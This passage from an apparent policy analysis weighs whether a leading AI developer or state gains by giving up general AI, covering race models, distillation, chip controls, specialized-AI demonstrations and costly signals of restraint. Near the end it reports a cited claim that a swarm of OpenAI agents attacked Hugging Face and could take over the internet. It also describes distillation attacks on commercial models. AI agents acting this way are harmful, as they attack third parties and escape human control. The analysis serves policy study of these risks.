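Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show whether any government rates the harm above the thresholds in the table.

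### Why the models disagree

Whether an actor would gain by leaving the race permanently depends most on the nature of the prize. Tan, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues all describe two states competing for a single prize. If one state left for good and the other believed it, the remaining state would be sure of winning and could be careful. None of the three papers examines this case, but their formulas imply that leaving could then be in the leaver's interest. In the RAND example, the leaver would get 20 for coming second to a careful winner and 60 − c from a mutual race, so leaving is better for it if c is more than 40. In Tan's example, the remaining state would wait until AGI was worth 220 instead of deploying at 20.

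In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no end point and each advance brings a firm more profit, so a firm may keep racing after its rivals have left. Companies that sell one model after another look more like these firms, while a government that fears a decisive strategic advantage looks more like a competitor for a single prize. Even for governments, the benefit of leaving depends on having only one rival, with no third competitor close behind.

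The models also differ over whether one actor's caution reduces the shared harm. It makes no difference in the RAND model, where a single reckless country exposes everyone to the full cost, or in Tan's, where the rival deploys anyway. A cautious leader reduces the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, because the leader's capability determines the risk, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, because the leader may still win. Self-interest therefore gives a leader with a solid lead more reason for restraint than a laggard, whose caution changes little.

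Uncertainty can strengthen or weaken the case for pausing. In Roussel and colleagues' model it strengthens the case, since cutting corners helps less when luck matters more. They describe this uncertainty, σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formulas assume that somebody always wins, so the model may understate the case for waiting if nobody is close to succeeding. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, uncertainty about a rival's hidden progress weakens the case for pausing because it gives each firm time to cheat. Abraham and colleagues leave out both kinds of uncertainty by assuming that the two countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. In practice, a government convinced that AGI is controllable may race against one that thinks it is not, even when both would stop if they agreed on the danger.

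## Whether a leader's restraint slows its rivals

A leader that stops might slow the whole field, because real followers get some of their progress from the leader. Most race models leave this out and assume that each competitor makes progress on its own.

If a leading company speeds up the field, its withdrawal from general AI should slow the field down. Dario Amodei accepted the premise in November 2026, when he admitted that Anthropic's strategy of getting competitors to copy its safety practices works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks the strategy has worked, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. How much a withdrawal would slow rivals depends on what they take from the leader and whether they can get it elsewhere.

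### What followers take from the leader

Followers learn from published methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. If a leader stops, its rivals can still use the methods it has already published and lose only the ones it would have published later. Leaders have also become more secretive, so rivals would lose less than they once would have. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other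 AI developers".

Followers also learn from the leader what is possible. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. Several other developers released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computation. A leader can't take back a demonstration like this, but if it stops developing general AI, followers have to use their own chips to find out which of the next ideas work. Departing staff can still pass on what they know, but a leader that has stopped produces no new know-how for them to take.

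Finally, a leader's progress makes investors and governments afraid of falling behind, much as ChatGPT alarmed Google. This fear could persist or even grow after the leader exits. When Amodei called for slower progress, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed President Trump's view that whoever wins AI, wins, and noted that people had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. A government that shares Trump's view would see a rival's withdrawal as a chance to get ahead.

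### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP, an American think tank, collects these allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

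Experts disagree about how much distillation helps rivals. Three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, take the strongest position in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. But some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and the two American models came out that August and September.

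Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built open models, is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects), he calls DeepSeek's share of the Claude exchanges, about 150,000, negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), enough to improve the later stages of training. But the best models now also need extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese developers would not be greatly hampered if distillation stopped.

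Epoch AI takes an intermediate position. It tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of capabilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is incomplete, and the savings are much larger on some tests than on others.

If a leader stopped training new general models but kept selling its old ones, followers could distill those until they caught up. If it withdrew them, followers could distill other companies' models instead. The agencies' advisory lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. A single company's exit would therefore do little to stop distillation, but if all the leading American developers exited, followers would eventually have no stronger models to distill.

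### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at 4.4 months by comparing the lengths of the tasks that models can complete. The gap varies more between individual releases. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

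Followers may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't prepare for private benchmarks as easily. Lambert also thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

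These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. To estimate the effect of an exit, one needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. Mozilla's figures allow both calculations. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones:

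- time since the leader was at the follower's level: log₂(1.74) × 5.5 = 4.4 months
- time for the follower to reach the leader's level: log₂(1.74) × 3.9 = 3.1 months

The second figure assumes that the follower keeps up its recent speed, which it achieved with the leader's help.

The leaders are also close to each other in capability, which is the main reason to think that progress does not depend on any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about 4.4 months of progress. If one of these developers had stopped pursuing general AI, the others would soon have reached the same point, and followers would have had almost as much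 to copy.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

Followers can copy an algorithm but not a chip, so the effect of an exit depends on how much each contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of about fivefold a year in the computation used to train the largest models. It also cites an estimate that algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year. The two gains multiply, so their shares have to be compared using logarithms. If efficiency triples each year, effective computation grows 15-fold and the share due to algorithms is

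ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41

The share is 30 percent if efficiency doubles and 53 percent if it grows sixfold.

The benefit of a better algorithm, though, can depend on how many chips a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A follower that copies such methods but has few chips gains less from them.

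### Estimating the delay

Suppose the capability that matters is 24 months of progress beyond today's frontier, at the recent pace. Let G be the number of months a follower needs to reach today's frontier, and D the months of progress it owes to distillation and would have to make up by itself. Let v be its speed without the leader, as a fraction of the recent pace. The leader would have reached the target in 24 months, so its exit delays the world by

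G + (24 + D)/v − 24 months

If distillation helps as much as tripling computation, D = 12 × ln 3 / ln 15, or 4.9 months. If it helps only as much as a 1.2-fold increase, D is 0.8 months. For v, if algorithms provide 40 percent of progress, a follower that copied three quarters of its algorithmic gains from the leader loses 30 percent of its speed, while one that copied a tenth loses 4 percent. The two fractions are guesses, chosen to represent heavy and light dependence.

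| Who leaves | Followers' dependence | G | D | v | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, with near-equals remaining | Heavy or light | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 months |
| All leading American developers | Light | 4 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 6 months |
| All leading American developers | Heavy | 4 | 4.9 | 0.70 | 21 months |

If the real gap is nine months, as the private benchmarks suggest, the last two delays become 11 and 26 months.

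There is some independent support for the heavy case. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

A follower with the same labour but a tenth of the computation would make progress at 10^−0.45, or 35 percent, of the leader's speed. Once it had nothing left to copy, its algorithmic progress would slow by about 65 percent, close to the three quarters assumed above. But the formula describes one company. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and can learn from each other, so together they would probably do better.

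The estimates are based on the leaders' recent pace, so they could also be too low if the leaders would have sped up. METR finds that AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. At 1.5 times their previous pace, the leaders would have covered the same distance in 16 months instead of 24, so their exit would cause eight more months of delay, provided that the followers did not speed up too.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. A single company's exit would gain far less time than that. The United States might gain that much by stopping all its developers, but only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones. Otherwise, the main effect would be that China takes the lead about half a year later.

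### How far chip controls have slowed China

A state that limits itself to specialized AI could also act to slow its rivals. The most important tool is export controls, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company cannot impose such controls on its rivals.

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. This could partly reflect Anthropic's greater wealth, but Lambert thinks some Chinese companies have more money than they can spend on research computation because chip supply is limited. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

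The shortage hasn't produced a steadily growing gap in capability. SCSP reports that the American lead on Epoch AI's index shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert attributes Moonshot's success with K3 to good execution on data, algorithms and tools.

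None of this proves that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have taken the lead if they had had unlimited chips. Most plausibly, the controls have kept China from overtaking the United States but not from following closely, since a follower can make up for missing chips by copying.

That would make chip controls more effective after a leader's exit, when followers have to do more of their own research. If tighter controls cut the growth of a follower's computation from fivefold to threefold a year, the delay would rise from 6 months to 12 in the table's light case and from 21 months to about 37 in the heavy case.

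These figures assume the controls remain effective. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through foreign cloud services, and China may eventually make enough good ones itself. Epoch AI expects the gap to last two or three years but is much less certain about later years. A restrained state would also have to watch its own data centres, because rivals could rent the chips its developers no longer needed.

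### Tighter security

If a follower obtained stolen weights for the leader's best model, it would reach today's frontier at once. G would fall to zero, undoing part of the delay. Unreleased models are especially valuable because they may be well ahead of anything on sale. A developer that stops building general AI therefore needs strong security for at least as long as its old models remain better than its rivals'.

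Distillation is harder to stop than theft because it uses a product the developer wants to sell. The American agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Chinese companies respond by spreading requests over many accounts and intermediaries. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while a model is sold online, and he expects chip restrictions to have far more effect.

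Withdrawing the model from sale would do more to prevent distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* notes that many people expected limits on the release of American frontier models to end large-scale distillation. Lambert thinks no leading developer will stop selling access soon, but one that has already abandoned general AI has less reason to continue.

### Whether a restrained state can keep its controls

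A state can restrict chip exports without building general AI, and it would have more reason to restrict them after giving up general AI. Amodei proposes a milder combination of restraint and chip controls, in which the United States would slow its own developers and negotiate with China while maintaining export controls. Under his plan, however, the United States would stay at the frontier.

A state that stopped pursuing general AI would find its chip export controls harder to defend at home. It could no longer say they protected its lead. Its chip companies would have lost some of their biggest domestic customers and would press for permission to sell abroad. Officials could still argue that the controls protect everyone from dangerous AI, but this would persuade only people who already accepted the reason for restraint.

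China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, and it might see chip controls as proof that the United States wanted to hold it back while keeping enough chips to resume building general AI. The United States could offer to lift the controls in return for verified limits on general AI, but China would have little reason to accept if it expected American domestic politics to end the controls anyway.

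Controls written into law, and enforced by the allies that make chips and chip-making equipment, would be more credible than ones a president could cancel. Even these would become less effective as China's own chip industry improved. A state that relied on them would therefore gain a few years at most, and would need a use for that time.

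## Persuading rivals by showing what specialized systems can do

A leader that gave up general AI could use the time it gained to persuade its rivals to do the same. If specialized systems visibly provided most of what rivals wanted, the extra benefit of general AI might look too small to justify the danger.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that general AI would currently add little to what controllable tools can deliver. He also thinks the United States and China would each gain far more from such tools than from dominating the planet. The second claim is demanding. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output could at most quadruple its share by taking everyone else's. For tools to quadruple its output within 20 years, about as long as Tegmark is willing to wait for general AI, they would have to add roughly 7 percentage points to its annual growth.

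In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that some cures would arrive later without general AI, and he considers this a real drawback. He replies that people can still build general AI once it is safe, with almost everyone sharing the benefits, but may not get a second chance if they rush. This is a good reason for everyone to wait together, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects its rival to go ahead.

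A simple comparison shows how much specialized systems would have to deliver. Let G be the value a rival places on general AI that works safely, S the value it expects from specialized systems alone, p the chance that general AI causes a catastrophe, and L the rival's loss if it does. The rival does better by holding back if

S > (1 − p)G − pL

Suppose p is 0.1, G is 100 and L is 200 (all invented numbers). The right side is 70, so specialized systems have to provide at least 70 percent of the benefits of general AI. If the rival also values dominance at 50, G rises to 150 and the right side to 115. Specialized systems would then have to be worth more than all the other benefits of general AI. The comparison also assumes that the rival avoids the catastrophe by holding back, which is false if someone else will build general AI anyway.

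Persuasion therefore depends on three conditions:

1. Rivals can see the benefits of specialized systems.
2. They want those benefits more than they want dominance.
3. They do not expect general models to do the same work better before long.

### Mammograms and driverless cars

Some of the best evidence that specialized AI is beneficial comes from medicine. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each mammogram for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

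Breast cancer screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally rare. AI also cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main outcome was less impressive. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This 12 percent difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer such cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20 percent worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

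The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women received a diagnosis between screenings. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. These results don't show whether AI saved lives.

The evidence on driverless cars shows a larger effect but relies on a weaker comparison. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injury, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 82 percent figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without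 it, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 percent lower, with no such adjustment.

An outside study found largely similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 percent for injury crashes and 68 percent for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The institute also warns that official data are too poor for continuous monitoring if driverless cars spread widely.

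Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways, and California later barred its cars from them, on 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was its second halt to Californian freeway rides that year.

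The benefits in both cases are real but hard for the public to see. A woman who goes for screening notices no difference, because the AI is used after she has left. Crashes that safer taxis avoid leave no footage, but a video of the Waymo trying to pass the police spread widely online. Officials who read the studies are easier to convince, and many Swedish regions have started using AI in breast screening. But better screening and safer taxis are a small part of what governments hope to get from general AI, so seeing these benefits would not show a rival that specialized systems could supply the rest.

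### What China wants from AI

The second condition concerns what rivals want, and the most important rival for an American leader is China. Its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, calls for applying AI throughout science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. One target is a penetration rate for new smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that cared mainly about winning a race to general AI might not give so much attention to everyday uses.

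Official commentary encourages this reading. The Gansu provincial government's *Beyond Sputnik* contrasts the Soviet satellite that set off the space race with the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it presents as a sign of China's commitment to peace and shared development. Any government, however, would like its rivals to believe this about its technology.

AI Plus is also quite different from a specialized-only policy. Agents that handle many kinds of office work usually run on general models, so a country that wants them everywhere must build or buy such models. The Chinese government does not seem to see applications as an alternative to frontier development. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reports that Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programmes since 2020, and that AI Plus added national targets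 linked to AGI. On this account, China's strategy has two parts meant to strengthen each other: breakthroughs at the frontier give the state control over general AI, and widespread use brings commercial value and political support.

Jamestown, an American think tank, may exaggerate how central AGI has become, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far of a Chinese race to superintelligence. But the persuasion argument requires a rival that would stop at applications, not just one that pursues general AI at a relaxed pace. China's leading developers are all working on general models with the government's encouragement.

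China could also have reasons to emphasize applications other than being content with them. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, and cites its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. AI Plus could be an attempt to correct that weakness. China is also short of advanced chips, so it might put more effort into using existing models until it can train larger ones. If it had plenty of chips and still chose not to train stronger general models, that would be good evidence that it was content with applications.

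### How long a specialized lead lasts

Even a rival that only wanted useful tools would have to consider whether general models might soon become better tools than specialized systems, as happened in mathematics within a year.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also relied partly on general AI, because DeepMind had used a version of its general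 model Gemini to translate a large collection of practice problems into Lean.

A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The seven-point difference means little by itself because the problems changed between the two contests, but the new models needed much less help and time.

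By late 2026 general models could do far more than solve contest problems. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether P equals NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reported both results on his blog, noted that the proofs came with versions for Lean, a specialized program that checks proofs. Specialized software was still important for checking the mathematics that general models had produced.

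If a leader had used AlphaProof in 2024 to argue that mathematicians did not need general AI, a rival persuaded to give up its general models would have fallen badly behind within two years. Governments that remember this will probably discount the next specialized success, even in a field where specialized systems might keep their lead.

Specialized systems will probably keep their lead longer in some fields than they did in mathematics, which suits general models unusually well because problems and answers are text and a computer can check the proofs. Driving requires purpose-built sensors and very fast reactions, and cancer screening depends on private medical images and regulators' approval. General models may also remain more expensive than a small program that does one job. But a rival deciding whether to give up general AI for decades has to guess which systems will be ahead in these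 fields at the end of that time, and the record in mathematics gives it little reason to expect that specialized ones will be.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

The best-known demonstration of a specialized system, DeepMind's AlphaGo, may have had the opposite of the desired effect. AlphaGo could only play Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the world's top player, in May 2017. In July 2017, China's State Council released *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. One target was a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* calculates that this meant a tenfold increase in three years.

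Many people call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet launch of 1957. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* recounts that the launch caused panic in the United States, which set up NASA soon afterwards. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) applied the comparison to the Go matches, citing *The New York Times*. The direct evidence is weaker than the comparison's popularity suggests. Quartz traces the newspaper's claim to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI, and who said only that the Go defeats had played a role in the government's AI plan.

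The other common argument is about timing. Kai-Fu Lee points out in *China*, an extract from his book *AI Superpowers*, that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's last game. But the government had finished the document by 8 July, six weeks after that game, and the experts from across the bureaucracy who drafted it could hardly have thought up, negotiated and written a national strategy so quickly. In February, three months before the match, the state had also agreed to fund a deep-learning laboratory led by the technology company Baidu.

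Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible cause, since it came 16 months before the plan. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, calls it "a watershed moment" because people all over China could watch it. The authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's match the following year, which suggests they understood how strongly the public might react.

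The most systematic evidence comes from Xiao's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, which applied the synthetic control method to more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. This method combines data series that an event did not affect into a stand-in that closely tracks the affected series before the event. The gap between the two afterward is the estimated effect. Xiao found that military publications about AI increased significantly after AlphaGo's 2016 success, and that their authors treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power.

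This is good evidence that AlphaGo attracted the attention of Chinese military researchers, but they did not write the 2017 plan, and publishing papers is much cheaper than funding an industry. The method can also credit AlphaGo with the effects of other events from the same period, such as the American government's 2016 AI research plan. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) notes that China's plan followed the American one by a year, and that China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI publications by 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten either champion. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) describes long-term growth in both countries' AI publications as remarkably stable and exponential, which makes it harder to credit any single event with China's rise.

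The plan also has ordinary political explanations. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* includes one interpretation that it was a product of China's tradition of central planning, "not a moonshot", and another that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters. China would very probably have adopted some ambitious AI policy without AlphaGo. The matches may have brought the policy forward, enlarged it or made it easier to persuade officials to support it, and they seem to have had a stronger effect on the military.

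### Copying the ambition without the restraint

Even a modest effect of this kind is a problem for the persuasion argument, because a program with no practical use made other people want more AI. The first wave of imitation was not specifically about general AI, since China's 2017 plan covered uses from speech recognition to Arctic exploration robots. But the researchers, data centres and funding that such a plan builds up can later serve general AI too, and China's local AGI programmes began three years after the plan.

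DeepMind was openly trying to build general AI and presented AlphaGo as a step towards it, so AlphaGo is not a fair test of how rivals would respond to a restrained leader. If DeepMind had credibly given up general AI before the matches, Chinese observers might have drawn a different lesson. Or they might have ignored DeepMind's intentions and asked what the American government could do with its methods. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Xiao's findings to show that foreign governments may treat a company's abilities as the state's own, even if the two are not closely linked. If so, a company would find it hard to reassure a foreign government by restraining only itself.

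The earlier comparison helps show which demonstrations are likely to backfire. A specialized success can raise a rival's estimates of both S, the value of specialized systems, and G, the value of general AI. It makes the rival less inclined to build general AI only if S rises by more than (1 − p) times the rise in G. If p is 0.1, a success that raises G by 20 has to raise S by more than 18. AlphaGo probably fell well short of this threshold. Playing Go is worth very little, but the victory came about a decade earlier than experts had expected, which suggested that AI in general was advancing faster than people had thought.

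The mammography trial is a better demonstration, because a rival learns almost nothing from a program that reads X-rays about how soon general AI will arrive or how powerful it will be. A leader hoping to persuade others would therefore do well to choose useful demonstrations over spectacular ones. Aguirre suggests an Apollo-scale government programme for controllable AI, including tools for scientists and software with mathematically proven security. Some of this would be useful to rivals without alarming them.

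But rivals can accept all these benefits without giving up general AI. A Chinese hospital can adopt AI-supported mammography screening while a company in the same city trains a larger general model. To change the company's plans, the leader would have to convince the Chinese government that general AI is too dangerous to build, and a successful screening program isn't evidence of that.

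## Whether others follow a unilateral example

A leader that gives up general AI in the hope that its rivals will follow needs them to believe it has really stopped, and to want to stop too. Convincing them is hard, because a leader that secretly kept working on general AI would make the same announcement as one that had stopped.

### Why rivals doubt a promise of restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest study a related promise, made by a state that builds general AI rather than one that declines to. They imagine that the United States acquires general AI well before anyone else. Adversaries who feared for their survival might attack before the AI was ready, so the United States tries to convince them that it would never use its AI to destroy them.

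Such a promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far stronger, when a penalty that looks heavy today might seem trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who gain overwhelming power may start to want different things.

A state can try to make its promise believable by accepting one of four kinds of cost:

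- **Tying hands:** the state pays only if it breaks its promise, for instance through damage to its reputation.
- **Sunk cost:** it pays at once, whatever it does later.
- **Installment cost:** it pays later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base.
- **Reducible cost:** it pays at once but can recover the money by keeping its promise, as with a deposit.

A little algebra shows why these differ. Suppose that breaking the promise brings a benefit B, and call the four costs T, S, I and R in the order of the list. The state's payoffs are

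- keeping the promise: −S − I
- breaking it: B − S − I − T − R

The sunk and installment costs, S and I, cancel, so the state keeps its promise only if T + R > B. These costs could still show whether a state is peaceful or aggressive, but only if an aggressive state would refuse to bear them. Patell and Guest think an aggressive state would bear them willingly, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready.

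T, the political penalty for breaking the promise, is probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less reason to care about foreign opinion. A deposit looks more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and a state with superior weapons might take it back.

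The most convincing measure would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes a promise impossible to break. For example, the United States might build AI that refuses to help destroy another country. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and adversaries would also need to know that no hidden system existed. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all. In those cases, a partly convincing promise might be enough to prevent a war.

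### Signals from a state that declines to build

A state that gives up general AI is in most respects easier to believe than the state in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which already has the decisive technology when it is tempted to break its promise. A state that gave up general AI would first have to build it. Other countries could notice and respond, and they would still be strong enough to punish it.

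The power shift problem also changes, because this state grows weaker relative to its rivals over time. It will be less able to take advantage of breaking its promise, but fear will give it more reason to break it. The type shift problem still applies in full, since the next government can resume the general AI development that the last one stopped.

| Signal | From a state that promises not to misuse powerful AI | From a state that declines to build it |
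|---|---|---|
| Tying hands (a law or public pledge) | Weak, because the state may become too strong to punish | Stronger abroad, but voters may welcome a return |
| Sunk cost (dismantling a programme) | Weak, because an aggressive state would pay too | Strong if it destroys what a return would require |
| Installment cost (lost revenue every year) | Weak, for the same reason | Moderate, because a secret military programme could outlast the losses |
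| Reducible cost (chips held abroad) | Promising, but perhaps too small | Stronger, because the host holds equipment needed for a return |

Sunk costs improve the most as signals. An honest state that dismantles its general AI programme loses little that it still wanted, while a state that meant to cheat loses the means of cheating. This difference makes a costly signal informative. Lost revenue is less informative, because a government could accept its companies' losses and continue the programme in secret.

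Restricting a state to specialized AI makes only part of verification easier. Outsiders can test whether a known protein model can do anything else, but they might still have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out hidden general models. A foreign host of the state's chips would have a similar problem, because the same chips can train both specialized and general systems.

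Even perfect credibility would reassure only a rival that was racing out of fear, not one that wanted to dominate.

### Anthropic's outside evaluators

No leading developer gave up general AI in 2026, but several took smaller steps unilaterally. Their competitors' responses are the closest available evidence on whether others would follow if one did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about such dangers.

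His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In Patell and Guest's terms, this ties the company's hands, because outsiders who can watch a model being trained are more likely to notice a broken promise.

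Competitors endorsed the plan within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Altman also called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

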